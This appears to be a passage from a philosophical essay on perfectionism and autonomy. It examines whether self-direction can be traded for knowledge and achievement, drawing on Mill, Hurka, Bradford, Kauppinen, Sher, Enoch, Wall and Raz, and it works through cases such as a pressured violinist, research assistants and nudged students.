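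The example is weak evidence about autonomy, though, because the automatons also lack pleasure, friendship and understanding. A better test would remove only the choice, and Mill discusses such a case in the same chapter. He says a man who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only an ape's power of imitation, while a man who chooses his own plan must observe, reason, judge and hold to his decision. Mill grants that other people might guide the imitator along a good path and keep him from harm, but he asks what such a man would be worth as a human being.

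Kauppinen (2022), in *Epistemic Welfare Bads and Other Failures of Reason*, describes a similar case in which a benevolent guru or dictator keeps people in ignorance, and they by accident pursue worthwhile ends and succeed. Kauppinen expects most of us to think that something very important is missing from their lives.

Mill's contrast combines choosing a plan with carrying it out, but a person can do either without the other. An engineer who did not choose to build a particular bridge may need every faculty on Mill's list to build it. So a person might lose the choice of what to do and keep most of what Mill admired.

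Kant's argument about perfecting others has a similar limit. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says that a person's perfection consists in her ability to set her own ends according to her own idea of duty. He argues that nobody else can do this for her, and that nobody else can have a duty to do what only she can do. The argument is convincing for this kind of perfection, since setting a person's ends for her does not give her the ability to set them herself. It is much less convincing for knowledge of Roman history or skill with a violin bow, which do not consist in setting ends.

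Perfectionists usually reply that other people can still create the conditions for a person's development. In a lecture at Oxford on public policy, Hurka gives examples such as subsidised theatre tickets, free exhibition catalogues, and talks before concerts.

The reply answers Kant, but it does not show that self-direction can be traded for knowledge or achievement, because nobody loses any self-direction when a theatre cuts its prices. A trade requires a case in which restricting someone's self-direction is itself one of the conditions for knowledge or achievement, as a father might claim about an hour of compulsory violin practice. To judge that claim, we need to know what makes knowledge and achievement good.

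### Knowledge and achievement as connections to the world

Hurka (2024) treats knowledge and achievement as ways of being rationally connected to reality, an account he also gave in "The Parallel Goods of Knowledge and Achievement" (2020). In knowledge, a person's mind comes to match the world, and in achievement she makes the world match a goal she has in mind. Each good has three elements and a connection between two of them.

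To know something, a person must believe it, it must be true, and she must believe it because of evidence that makes it probable. The fact that makes her belief true must also help to explain why she has that evidence. When she sees a sheep in a field, for example, the sheep causes the experience that is her evidence. This condition fails in an example from the philosopher Edmund Gettier. You have good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, so you conclude that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Your belief is true and you have good reason for it, but it isn't knowledge, because Brown's being in Barcelona doesn't help to explain your evidence.

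To achieve something, a person must pursue a goal, succeed, and act competently. For Hurka, acting competently means choosing means because they have the highest, or nearly the highest, chance of success among those available, provided that the chance is not negligible. An Olympic sprinter who is one of three equal favourites has only about a 0.3 chance of winning, but if she runs her best race and wins, that is an achievement. Winning a lottery is not, although buying a ticket is the best way to do it. The person's competence must also explain the success. If an archer aims well, but one gust blows the arrow off course and another blows it back, she hits the target without achieving much. Hurka suggests that this is because the arrow did not get there in the way she assumed it would.

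The connection between the elements adds value of its own. In Hurka's illustration, two elements worth 5 units each separately might be worth 15 together. He leaves open how much the connection adds, but tentatively thinks competence alone is worth more than success alone, and justification alone more than truth alone. In his view, a scientist who carefully builds a theory on misleading evidence has done better than one whose baseless guess turns out to be right.

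On these figures, a student who tries to prove a theorem, works competently and fails has 5 units. If her tutor writes the proof for her, she has what she wanted, but the competence was his, so she has at most the 5 units for success. The tutor's help has added nothing to her achievement, even if she was certain to fail without it, and on Hurka's tentative ranking it has left her worse off.

Knowledge differs from achievement because one person can pass it to another. If the tutor tells her the theorem is true, and she has good reason to trust him, she can know it. His word is her evidence, and he gave it because the theorem is true. Hurka adds that people usually come to believe things by looking or listening, without meaning to form a belief. A student whose school makes her sit through a chemistry class may therefore come to know things she never set out to learn, whereas achieving a goal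 requires pursuing it.

Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) emphasizes struggle more. On her theory, an achievement is a difficult process that competently causes a product, and a process is difficult when it takes effort. According to von Kriegstein's *Perfection and Success*, Bradford explains the value of achievement by two human capacities. A person exercises practical reason when she makes good plans for reaching her goals, and her will when she puts intense effort into carrying them out.

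For Bradford, acting competently means having a large share of the justified true beliefs one could have about the parts of the activity. According to Epoché Magazine, von Kriegstein objects that people can be competent without this knowledge where explicit knowledge is irrelevant. A violinist who cannot explain how she produces her tone seems to be an example.

Neither theory requires that the person chose the goal, but Kauppinen's does. In his view, reason has built-in aims, and a person flourishes by realizing them. Practical reason aims at competently realizing a harmonious set of worthwhile ends that the person has chosen for herself. Theoretical reason aims at understanding fundamental subjects, and inquiry into them may include cooperating with other people and deferring to them. Kauppinen also thinks that the end matters more than the means in action, while the method matters more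 than the subject in inquiry. On this account, a person loses less when someone else decides what she studies than when someone else decides what she does with her life.

Hurka suggests that determining facts about one's own life, especially the large ones that organize the rest, may have special value. Self-direction would then be an especially valuable kind of achievement. A person who pursues a goal that someone else chose for her lacks this value, but she can still have the ordinary value of achieving the goal.

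### The violinist

Suppose a father makes his daughter practise the violin from the age of six, and at thirty she is a virtuoso who plays because she wants to. Her father could force her to stand in a room and play scales, but not to develop the abilities that Hurka (2024) finds in skilled musicians, such as hearing a new melody as an ordered whole or placing a note at the exact moment when it will have the greatest effect. She had to listen for the order and the timing herself, and he could only make it more likely that she would.

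On Hurka's theory, what she did as a child can still count as an achievement, even though she was only trying to stay out of trouble. He holds that the value of an achievement does not depend on the value of its final goal, which is how he explains the value of games. Getting a ball into a hole is a trivial goal, but a golfer's success is still an achievement because he reaches it in a complex and precise way. A sonata can be just as complex and precise when a child plays it to avoid a row. She lacks some autonomy and what Hurka calls virtue, the love of good things for their own sake.

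Hurka and Bradford disagree about which years of the violinist's life contain the achievement. By thirty, she can easily play pieces that few others can play at all. Bradford considers a similar virtuoso and accepts that his performance is not an achievement for him, because it takes no effort. On Bradford's view, the valuable part was the violinist's training, which took place under her father's control. Her reluctance might even have made it more valuable, since an hour of practice takes more effort from a child who hates it.

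Hurka thinks that a virtuoso's effortless performance is obviously a valuable achievement. He objects that on Bradford's view a virtuoso would do better to give up the violin and struggle with some new skill. Hurka does not deny that effort has value, but he thinks achievements can also be objectively difficult because they involve many varied and precise steps. On his theory, much of the violinist's achievement comes in adulthood, when she directs herself.

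This affects how the father should decide. On Bradford's view, the daughter receives much of the benefit during the years of compulsion, even if she never plays again after leaving home. On Hurka's view, the father is taking away self-direction now in the hope of a larger good later, most of which depends on whether she continues. Whether she comes to accept a preference that began in pressure therefore affects the size of the gain, apart from any question about her autonomy.

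### The researcher

Suppose a supervisor wants to establish a result that requires two experiments, each of which requires two preparatory tasks. That makes seven goals. In a simple model of Hurka's, each goal a person achieves is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. The four tasks are worth 1 unit each, the experiments 3 each, and the final result 7, for a total of 17.

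Now consider three research assistants who do all the practical work on this plan:

| What the assistant pursues | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks, the experiments and the final result | 4 + 6 + 7 | 17 |
| The tasks and the experiments, without knowing what they are for | 4 + 6 | 10 |
| The tasks only, as four separate jobs | 4 | 4 |

None of the three chose the plan, but the assistant who understands it and wants to establish the result has as many units as someone who invented the plan and carried it out alone. The other two have fewer because they do not share its higher goals, so in this case ignorance of the plan lowers the total more than obedience to it does. Hurka attaches no importance to the exact numbers, and the pattern does not depend on them.

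The assistant who understands the plan may still lack something the supervisor has. Hurka suggests that shaping what others do in a joint project may have more value than adding one's own part. He also values goals that organize a long stretch of a person's life. An assistant whose supervisor moves him to an unrelated project every year might do excellent work on each and never have such a goal. Variety in the work also matters. An assembly-line worker makes many movements to earn a day's pay, but their number adds little value because they are nearly all the same. Much the same is true of an assistant who fills ten thousand identical test tubes.

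The assistant with four separate jobs is also a problem for Bradford's account of competence. He may know everything about each job without knowing that together they will establish a result. Hurka points out that, on Bradford's view, he competently produces that result, which is hard to believe. Kim (2019), in *Achievement and the Value of Knowledge*, argues from how achievement relates to credit and luck that it requires knowledge. If that is right, keeping a worker ignorant can deprive him of the achievement as well as the knowledge.

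### The answer accepted on trust

A woman asks a physicist what determines how fast objects fall, and she accepts the law he tells her without understanding it. Whether she knows the law depends partly on how she came to trust him. If she had picked him by chance from eight people, and the other seven would have told her something false, her belief would be true by luck. So she can leave the physics to someone else, but she still has to judge whom to ask.

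Virtue epistemologists think that knowledge is a kind of achievement, because the knower's own competence must explain why her belief is true. On that view the woman's claim to know the law looks weak, since the physicist deserves most of the credit for her being right. Hurka thinks this view confuses two goods. A person can acquire very valuable knowledge, such as knowledge of a scientific law, just by reading a book. Finding out how many blades of grass were in a lawn a hundred years ago would be immensely difficult, but the knowledge would be trivial. If knowledge were valuable as an achievement, knowing the number of blades would be worth more than knowing the law.

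But her trust does limit the value of what she knows. Hurka gives more value to a truth when a person has used it to explain others, and he uses the same simple model here. Suppose the woman knows the law and six facts about falling objects. If she sees no connection between them, each of the seven items is worth 1 unit, for a total of 7. If she uses the law to explain the six facts, the law is worth 7 units and the total is 13.

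The physicist could tell her that the law explains the facts, and she could accept that on trust as well. But this would not be understanding as Kauppinen describes it. A person who understands a car engine knows how the parts depend on each other, so she can work out what would have happened if the choke had been open, which someone who has only memorized the explanation cannot do. A good teacher can make the connections easier to see, but the woman has to see them herself.

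### Which trades are possible

Trading autonomy for another good defeats itself when someone else takes over the activity in which the good consists. A tutor who writes a student's proof has not given her an achievement, whether he imposed his help or she begged for it. Her consent makes the trade less objectionable but no more successful. Forced friendship fails for the same reason, and so does trying to make someone independent by making all her decisions for her. The trade fails only with respect to that good, though. The student may still gain knowledge by reading the proof, and she may get a better mark.

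In other trades, the person keeps the good but loses part of it. The assistant who runs the experiments without knowing their purpose gets 10 units instead of 17, and the woman who accepts the law on trust gets 7 instead of 13. Before weighing the smaller gain against the loss of autonomy, we should ask whether the person needs to lose so much of the good. The supervisor could explain the plan, which would give the assistant more achievement and leave him no less free. Many trades of this kind are bad because a better one is available, and we can see this without settling how much autonomy is worth.

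A trade is real when the person gives up some choice but still carries out the whole activity. The assistant who understands the plan has made such a trade. So has an orchestral violinist who follows the conductor's tempo and takes part in a symphony she could never have played alone, and so has a student whose school makes her take physics, if she learns to explain things with it. These cases show only that giving up some autonomy can bring other goods. The loss may still outweigh the gain, or other people may have no right to impose it.

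Kauppinen's view leaves fewer real trade-offs between autonomy and achievement, because achievement requires a person to have chosen her ends. The orchestral violinist meets this condition, since she chose to join the orchestra, and so does an assistant who applied for his job. But a son whose parents force him into the family business fails to realize the aim of practical reason, even if he runs it brilliantly. Hurka would say that the son has achieved a great deal but that something valuable is missing.

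### Great works and the people who make them

All of this assumes that knowledge and achievement are good because they make someone's life better or more excellent. Some perfectionists also believe that great achievements in art and science have value beyond any effect on human lives, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls nonhumanistic perfectionism. Someone who cared only about the works would have little reason to share Mill's regret about the automatons if their churches were as beautiful as those built by people.

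The American philosopher Thomas Nagel has described a less extreme view. Hurka quotes his remark that many people regard the mere existence of fundamental understanding "somewhere in the species" as worth substantial sacrifices. On this view, it matters that somebody has proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and it matters much less how many others can follow the proof. The understanding must belong to a human being, so automatons would not be enough. But one person may be enough, so others could give up much of their own knowledge and self-direction to help that person get it.

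Suppose a laboratory has one brilliant director and forty assistants, each of whom performs isolated tasks he does not understand. A perfectionist who cares about the assistants' lives has to count what each of them is missing, but one who cares only about the discovery can ignore it. The second perfectionist may think it worth trading away a worker's autonomy even if this undermines the knowledge or achievement in his own life, as long as the work gets done. If a patron forces a composer to finish a symphony, she mainly cares whether the symphony will be any good.

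With this freedom, she also needs a different justification for compulsion. A school can justify making a student learn mathematics by saying that she benefits. The patron who forces the composer to work for the sake of the music cannot say this. He is using the composer for the sake of something else, which many people will think worse than paternalism. Hurka gives Nagel's concern only a supplementary place. He thinks the main perfectionist aim should be a good life for everyone, and the policies he draws from Nagel's view are ones like paying for research. He also points out that one person can rarely make such discoveries without a body of other researchers, so in practice the view supports educating many people.

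### The objection from success

Discussions of individual lives have focused mostly on the person's own activity. Human nature perfectionism explains simply why this activity matters, since it holds that a person's good lies in exercising capacities such as reason. Von Kriegstein objects that the theory cannot explain the value of knowledge and achievement, which are supposed to be its best examples, because both require success and a person can exercise her capacities perfectly and still fail.

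Von Kriegstein imagines two equally good candidates who submit equally strong applications to the same university in successive years. The university accepts the first and rejects the second only because it has set aside more places for rowers in the second year. Only the successful applicant has achieved something, and in that respect her life is going better, but she has not exercised her abilities any more fully. Von Kriegstein accepts that circumstances can matter in other ways. A person whose enslavers force him to do hard labour all day may have no chance to develop his reason. The theory can explain why that is bad for him, but it cannot explain why success matters once two people have used their capacities equally well.

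A defender could say that success adds nothing, and that knowledge and achievement are good only for the thinking and effort that go into them. Von Kriegstein thinks this is the best reply open to her, but most people believe that achieving something is better than failing through bad luck. Sher argues instead that many of our capacities are directed at goals, so that what has value is exercising them successfully. Von Kriegstein answers that the goals Sher identifies are too modest, since true belief is less than knowledge, and deciding on the basis of one's weightiest reasons is less than achievement. A defender also cannot choose a more ambitious goal just because she already thinks that knowledge and achievement are good, if the theory is supposed to explain why they are. And even if a capacity has a goal, a person who reaches it has not necessarily exercised the capacity better than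 one who narrowly misses.

Kauppinen's theory avoids the last of these problems because he locates the good in realizing reason's aims rather than in exercising reason to a higher degree. He still has to show that those aims are as rich as he claims. Von Kriegstein's argument also applies only to people who recommend the theory because it explains a plausible list of goods. He allows that someone could defend its basic principle directly, as Hurka tried to do in *Perfectionism*.

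The objection matters for trades because it affects what a person can gain from guidance. Suppose a student can work on a problem of her own choosing, with a one in three chance of solving it, or on one her mentor picks, with a two in three chance. She would work equally competently on both, and Hurka's figures are 5 units for competence alone and 15 for competence that leads to success. If only the exercise of her capacities counts, each problem is worth 5 units, and she would gain nothing by giving up her choice. If success counts as well, her own problem is worth about 8.3 units on average and the mentor's about 11.7, so she would gain about 3.3 units of achievement to weigh against the lost choice.

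## Guiding people's choices while keeping them self-directed

In *Beyond Neutrality* (1997), George Sher argues that a preference can be fully a person's own even if it began with coercion. For example, a violinist whose father forced her to practise as a child may play at thirty because she wants to. Sher's target is neutralism, the view that a state should never favour one idea of how to live over another. He thinks that some traits, activities and relationships really are better than others, and that a state may promote them as long as it also protects a suitable set of legal rights.

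Sher is less demanding than Hurka. He thinks individuals and governments ought to promote perfectionist goods but need not maximize them, so a school may leave a student alone even when a little pressure would benefit her.

### Autonomy as responding to reasons

Some neutralists argue that if each person has a pre-eminent interest in living autonomously, a government does the most good by not acting on any opinion about the good life. Sher (1997), in *Autonomy and neutrality (1)*, replies that the methods of promoting other values are "far less inimical to autonomy than is generally supposed".

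His reply depends on his view that a person is autonomous when she acts in response to reasons, which she has whether or not she notices them. Grill (2012), in *Neutrality as a Constraint on Political Reasoning*, quotes Sher as saying that an agent's reasons are "provided by his situation". The student's situation provides several. Mathematics is worth understanding, she is unusually good at it, and it takes hours she could otherwise spend composing. She directs herself well if considerations like these, rather than a misleading form, determine what she does.

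In *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, Knutzen (2020) places Sher among the philosophers who think autonomy requires a capacity to recognize and respond to genuine reasons. Formal accounts, such as Frankfurt's, require only that a person's attitudes fit together or arise in the right way. Knutzen objects that formal accounts treat facts and values differently without good cause. Suppose one man drinks poison because someone lied about what was in the glass, and another drinks it because his upbringing left him unable to see that his life has value. A formal theorist can easily say that the lie reduced the first man's autonomy, but has more trouble saying the same about the second man's upbringing.

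One worry is that responding to the right reasons is not the same as governing oneself. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* discusses a rival ideal, orthonomy, which amounts to good governance rather than self-governance. If autonomy meant choosing what one has most reason to choose, a student who chose badly would lack autonomy, and her school could overrule her without taking any away. Knutzen's version avoids this result because it requires the capacity to appreciate reasons, not a correct choice. Adam and Eve are autonomous if they can appreciate the reasons that bear on eating the fruit, even if they eat it. Likewise, the student's choice to drop mathematics can be foolish and still autonomous.

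Sher also explains the other goods in terms of capacities. In *Perfectionism: A theory*, a later chapter of his book, he lists knowledge, excelling at what one does, virtue, and close and loving relationships. He thinks these goods differ irreducibly but get their value from a single source, the broad capacities that human beings share. He therefore calls their value "inherent" and reserves "intrinsic" for value a thing would have whatever else were true.

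The capacities matter because their goals are ones people can hardly avoid having. For example, anyone who thinks is trying to get things right. Simon Clarke (2012), in *Prophylactic Neutrality, Oppression, and the Reverse Pascal's Wager*, cites Sher's treatment of sex to show how this requirement limits the list. Sher does not count reproduction as a goal that makes some sexual activity better than the rest, because many people have no interest in having children.

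One goal Sher recognizes is deciding on the basis of one's weightiest reasons, which is close to what he means by autonomy. This makes autonomy and knowledge goods of the same general kind. According to Clarke, Sher treats autonomy as one important good among others, including happiness and the satisfaction of desires. He can therefore weigh it against them.

### What each method does to the student's autonomy

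The school could give the student arguments, offer her an incentive, shape her preferences without reasoning with her, or remove her other options. If autonomy is responsiveness to reasons, these methods affect it quite differently.

Argument is the safest way to guide people's choices while keeping them self-directed. A teacher who shows a student why a proof is beautiful points her to a reason she already had for studying mathematics, and she can judge it for herself. He damages her autonomy only if he misleads her, for instance by hiding how many mathematics graduates leave the subject.

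Incentives are more ambiguous. In *Autonomy and neutrality (2)*, Sher asks whether they disrespect a person by preventing her from judging her options on their merits, or respect her by giving her more attractive options to judge. Money is useful, so a student who continues studying mathematics for a large prize is responding to a reason. But the prize has nothing to do with why mathematics is worth understanding, and she may stop thinking about its value while pursuing the prize.

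Threats have the same structure, which is awkward for the account, because a student who stays in the class to avoid expulsion also has an excellent reason. Sher has no doubt that coercing someone, even for his own good, shows disrespect because it prevents him from choosing as he thinks best. But that objection is about how we should treat people, and it does not explain how a person who sensibly gives in to a threat has become less responsive to reasons. Neutralists who appeal to respect want a nearly complete prohibition on promoting the good, so they do not have to weigh autonomy against anything.

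Non-rational shaping reduces responsiveness more directly. The school might fill its corridors with portraits of glamorous mathematicians so that pupils unthinkingly associate the subject with success. Sher asks what is disrespectful about taking benign advantage of a causal process that would happen anyway. Pupils pick up attitudes to mathematics from their friends and from films, and they lose little if the school replaces one accidental influence with another. This is a fair point about a pupil who has never considered the subject. It is weaker for the student, because the portraits would replace a preference that she has weighed and would still hold if she knew everything about where mathematics leads.

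Responsiveness to reasons seems least adequate as a complete account of autonomy when people's options are closed off. Raz's man in the pit may ration his food sensibly and so respond to every reason his situation provides, but he is hardly leading his own life. Sher could add that autonomy needs a reasonable range of reasons to respond to, but even that may not be enough. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall imagines a person who always gets what she would have chosen, because she would have chosen it, but never has any control over the matter. He thinks something is missing from her life. A school would be treating its pupils this way if it worked out each pupil's considered choice in advance and simply enrolled her accordingly.

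### From pressure to good reasons

Sher argues that pressure can lead to autonomy even when it reduces autonomy at the time. The argument has these steps:

1. Pressure or influence gets a person to take up a worthwhile activity.
2. By doing it, she becomes acquainted with features that she could not appreciate from outside.
3. Those features are good reasons to value the activity.
4. She comes to prefer the activity because of them.
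5. From then on her preference responds to reasons, so she pursues the activity autonomously, whatever first caused her to take it up.

Suppose the misleading form works, and the student stays in mathematics because she doesn't notice that she could leave. At sixteen she thinks of the subject as a set of procedures that she can carry out faster than her classmates. A year later she meets Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number, and she wants to know what else people can settle by thinking. By twenty-five she is doing research. Although the form bypassed her judgment, she now has her own reasons for doing mathematics.

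Ordinary life gives the argument a good deal of support. Parents make children read, wash and sit through concerts long before the children understand why. If preferences formed under pressure could never become a person's own, hardly any adult would be autonomous.

It shows only that the loss may be temporary. The student could learn everything that is good about mathematics and still prefer composing, for equally good reasons. The school could not then conclude that she has failed to respond to the value of mathematics, since Sher himself thinks the good takes many forms.

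Sher also argues that if some loss of autonomy remains, other goods may outweigh it. Because he does not rank autonomy above all other goods, he needs only some cases in which the gain is clearly larger, not a general rate of exchange between autonomy and knowledge. The student's case looks promising, since she loses control of one choice at sixteen and gains an understanding that may last her whole life.

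However, this outweighing argument is weaker as a fallback than it appears. If the student comes to see the point of mathematics, she loses less autonomy and also gains more knowledge and achievement, because she makes the connections between ideas herself. If she never does, the loss of autonomy lasts longer and she gains less to outweigh it. The school therefore most needs the argument when the student has gained least from the class. Skills such as reading, which people can learn reluctantly, are an exception.

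Clarke's broader worry is that if a good life matters enough, its value might also outweigh letting people choose their religion. Sher answers that legal rights can block the worst abuses, and that most people with strong views about the good can moderate their demands. Clarke replies that the rights may themselves reflect a commitment to neutrality in the most important matters, with room outside them for things like arts funding. He then reverses Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because we risk little by believing and a great deal by not believing. Clarke argues that because we don't know whether the truth about the good would justify oppression, we should choose a neutral state, which gives up some benefits but avoids a disaster.

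The wager depends on how much people lose when the state is neutral, and Sher thinks many of them end up with worse lives than they could have had. The wager is also a much better argument against compelling people than against subsidizing concerts. As a precaution, Sher accepts that nobody should support a law based on a conception of the good that she has not scrutinized by her usual standards. Grill points out that these are the deliberator's own standards. A headmaster who is sincerely and carefully wrong about the student would therefore satisfy them.

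### Preferences that began in confinement or manipulation

The later-reasons argument must exclude some preferences that only look like responses to reasons. A person who cannot have something may stop wanting it, like Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. For example, a pupil who wants to be a musician might enter a boarding school that teaches only mathematics and, after a year, say that he never cared much for music.

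In an article on adaptive preferences, David Enoch suggests that people may form them for reasons of the wrong kind. The comfort of wanting what one has may be a reason to be glad of the new preference, but it has no bearing on whether mathematics is better than music. Sher's account seems to give the right result here. The pupil's preference does not respond to the merits of mathematics, since he would have come to prefer whatever the school taught.

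Confinement does not always have this effect. A prisoner may take up chess because there is nothing else to do, discover the game's depth, and join a club when he gets out. He too adapted to his situation, but he found real reasons to value chess. So we cannot tell whether a preference is autonomous just by learning that it began in confinement.

Manipulation is a harder test. Suppose a tutor makes the student love mathematics through flattery, staged successes and quiet remarks against her musical friends. At twenty-five she can explain accurately what is worthwhile in the subject. Theorists who think autonomy depends partly on how a preference was formed will say that hers is defective. Sher would care more about whether her reasons are good and whether she holds the preference because of them.

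Her reasons for loving mathematics are good, but people are skilled at finding reasons for what they already want. We can test whether she has done this by imagining that the tutor had used the same methods to interest her in collecting bus tickets. If she would now be just as eloquent about bus tickets, her reasons do not explain why she loves mathematics. If she would have become bored, her judgment is part of the explanation, and the preference is more plausibly her own.

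Responding to reasons includes responding to the reasons against one's choice. The tutor's remarks may have left her unable to see what was good about her friends or their music. If so, she could be right about everything she says in favour of mathematics and still be choosing without seeing part of her situation. The tutor also wronged her, whatever she now thinks of the result.

### Enoch on nudging

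In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch (2023) asks why nudges seem to offend against autonomy even when nobody is deceived or coerced. He distinguishes sovereignty, which is having the final say over what happens, from non-alienation, which is living by one's deep commitments. A dieter who gives in to a dessert has sovereignty but not non-alienation. If his son takes the dessert away, he keeps to his diet but no longer has the final say.

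In Enoch's main example, he keeps kosher but is sometimes tempted by bacon. The owner of the cafeteria where he eats knows that people tend to take food at eye level, so she puts the bacon elsewhere. He can still take it without extra trouble, and the arrangement helps him live by his commitments. It doesn't seem to harm either value, but Enoch thinks something is still missing.

Enoch argues that full autonomy requires a person to live by her commitments because she is in control. He compares this to a skilled archer who hits the target by a fluke. The hit falls short, as it would on Hurka's account of achievement, because it did not come from the archer's skill. If the man resists the bacon himself, we can explain why he didn't take it by saying that it was his choice and he keeps kosher. If he was nudged, a good explanation also has to mention the owner.

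The student's case is worse than the cafeteria case because the diner is already committed to keeping kosher, while the student has no commitment to mathematics. If she is committed to composing, the form both breaks the connection and leads her away from what she cares about.

Her later choices may differ. We have to mention the form to explain why she stayed in the class at sixteen, but we can explain why she applied for a doctorate at twenty-two by saying that she loves the subject and decided to. So someone who accepts Enoch's analysis can agree with Sher about her later choices while denying that they make the earlier one more autonomous.

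Enoch and Sher seem to disagree about timing. Enoch imagines that you wait until after a good dinner to ask your partner to agree to a holiday, because she is easier to persuade then. He thinks this arguably offends against her autonomy to some extent, even if she reasons better after dinner. But if autonomy is responsiveness to reasons, choosing the moment when she reasons best should make her decision more autonomous.

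Suppose the school knows that the student thinks most clearly in the morning and schedules her interview for nine o'clock. Sher's view seems better here, because the interview has to take place at some time and scheduling it early hides nothing from her. Enoch accepts that people never choose free from influences, and he allows that the verdict in cases of timing may depend on how noticeable the influence is.

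This makes his "because" hard to pin down. A kind word from a colleague, or the temperature of the room, may also have helped the man resist the bacon, and neither threatens his autonomy. Enoch therefore relies on what a good explanation would mention, not on causes alone, and two people may disagree about what it would mention. He also leaves open which nudges are wrong.

### Worse options for a while

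Sher's later-reasons argument is about how a person's preferences change, while Wall is concerned with her options. Because Wall values autonomy as a pattern over a whole life, he can accept worse options for a period if they lead to a more autonomous life overall. For example, a ballet student may have a fixed timetable for three years and then a choice of companies and roles that she could not otherwise have had.

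A student can gain one kind of later benefit without the other. Two more years of mathematics may open engineering and economics to a student who hates it throughout. Another student may come to love mathematics so much that she neglects everything else and leaves school with fewer options. Wall's argument would support keeping the first student in the class, and Sher's would support keeping the second.

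On the whole-life view, the case for restriction also depends on a future that nobody can guarantee. Two restricted years at sixteen may be followed by sixty freer ones, but a person of seventy has much less time to benefit. If the student dies at nineteen, the restriction will have taken up most of the time in which she could have directed herself, without giving her the intended benefit.

If Wall is right that enticing options can draw people away from their own plans, the school has a reason to help a student resist distractions, but only distractions from her own plans. If she has decided to compose, the school's prize for continuing with mathematics may be one of them.

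Wall recognizes that people's interest in carrying out their plans can conflict with their interest in being open to new ways of living that might lead them to revise those plans. A student who planned to be a mathematician but becomes absorbed in music could be giving in to temptation or discovering something better. Her earlier plan cannot settle which, because it would count against any change of mind. Sher's account helps more because it lets the student ask what the music offers that is worth having, and whether it would still attract her if she calmly considered all her reasons.

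### What an observer could look for

An outside observer cannot judge the student's case by her gratitude alone, because the violinist, the adapted pupil and the manipulated student would all say they are glad. Whether they continue after the pressure ends is not enough evidence either, since people can keep a habit for years without having reasons for it.

A better sign is whether people's choices vary with their reasons. Suppose two schools each steer 100 students back into mathematics and then remove all the pressure. In each school, half of the students have a stronger reason to leave because they need the time for another serious pursuit.

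| Students who continue | North school | South school |
|---|---|---|
| Of 50 with no competing pursuit | 45 | 30 |
| Of 50 with a serious competing pursuit | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 60 |

The schools have the same overall continuation rate. At North, most students who had more reason to leave did so, which suggests that the guidance preserved their judgment or even improved it. At South, having another pursuit made no difference to whether students continued, perhaps because they continue out of habit or because the school has persuaded them not to take their other interests seriously.

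The comparison applies only to groups. A student with a serious competing pursuit may have excellent reasons for continuing, and the observer may be wrong about who has the stronger reason to leave. To judge a single student's reasons, the observer can ask what would change her mind and, if that happens, see whether it does. If she says she is continuing because she wants to do research, but she stays after learning that she could not bear a researcher's life, that was probably not her real reason.

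An observer can also look at decisions that the guidance never covered. Enoch contrasts nudging with boosting, which influences people by improving their reasoning instead of bypassing it. A mentor who taught the student how to compare courses, as well as which one to take, should have left her better at choosing a university or a job without him, and able to tell him when he is wrong. If after three years she has never disagreed with him and still brings him every decision, he has probably been replacing her judgment, even if all his advice was good.

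## Autonomy as the centre of a good life

A student who brings her mentor every decision for three years may still learn a great deal of mathematics. Whether the mathematics could make up for the self-direction she gave away depends partly on what kind of value autonomy is. Philosophers who treat it as more than one excellence among several may be making any of four claims:

- Autonomy is the only thing that is good in itself for a person.
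- Autonomy is one good among several, but it outranks the rest.
- Autonomy is the manner in which people should pursue the other goods.
- Autonomy is a central part of a good life for people in modern societies.

Hardly any perfectionist makes the first claim. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall calls it possible but not very plausible. Anyone who thinks that autonomy is good for people whatever they want has accepted one good that doesn't depend on desire, and the best sceptical arguments against such goods count equally against all of them. Among political philosophers, Ben Colburn comes fairly close to the claim. He understands autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision, and he argues that a state can promote it without taking sides on other ideals. But this is a claim about what governments may aim at, and it does not imply that a citizen's friendships or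 learning are worth nothing.

Mill comes closest to the second claim. He called individuality one of the elements of well-being, which suggests it is one good among several, yet he would not let society coerce an adult for her own good, however much she stood to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on perfectionism raises a doubt about this. Suppose banning a dangerous drug would keep many people from ruining their lives and infringe the individuality of only a few. If the aim is for people to have good lives, we need some explanation of why individuality should outweigh the harm prevented.

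Mill also wrote that if a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, his own "mode of laying out his existence" is the best because it is his own, not because it is best in itself. Taken literally, this means such a person can never choose the wrong life, since choosing it would make it the best. Mill did not believe that, and he thought people should warn one another against foolish choices. He went on to compare finding a life with finding a coat, which fits only if it is made to measure or the buyer has a whole warehouse to choose from. On this comparison, a person's choice matters because she usually knows her own measurements best, and a mentor who knew them better could choose for her without loss. Wall concludes more modestly that a life gains something from being lived on one's own terms, whatever else is good or bad about it.

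Wall's view that autonomy's value is adverbial is a mild version of the third claim, because he thinks people can realize other goods without autonomy. Kauppinen's view that achievement requires self-chosen ends is a stronger version.

Raz is the main defender of the fourth claim, and Wall's book of 1998 develops a similar view.

### Raz on societies that expect people to choose

Raz describes an autonomous person as part author of his own life. Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, sets out the conditions: the mental abilities needed to reason and plan, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. An adequate range must include important choices and leave room for thoughts other than survival. Raz's man in the pit has only trivial choices, and his woman hunted by a wild beast can think only about staying alive. Raz thinks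 that the capacity for autonomy is valuable only because exercising it is. On this view, someone who has every ability and opportunity to run her own life, but lets her mother decide where she works and whom she marries, is missing the exercise of autonomy that makes the capacity valuable.

In *The Morality of Freedom*, his argument that autonomy is central to a good life goes roughly like this:

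1. A person's life goes well largely through her success in worthwhile pursuits and relationships that she has willingly taken up.
2. Which of these are open to her depends on the practices of her society. For example, someone can design buildings anywhere, but she can be an architect only where people recognize the profession.
3. In modern industrial societies, many of these practices assume choice. Adults choose their occupations, their spouses and where they live, and the choosing is part of what a career or a marriage means to them.
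4. So people in these societies can live well only if they are fairly successful at directing their own lives.

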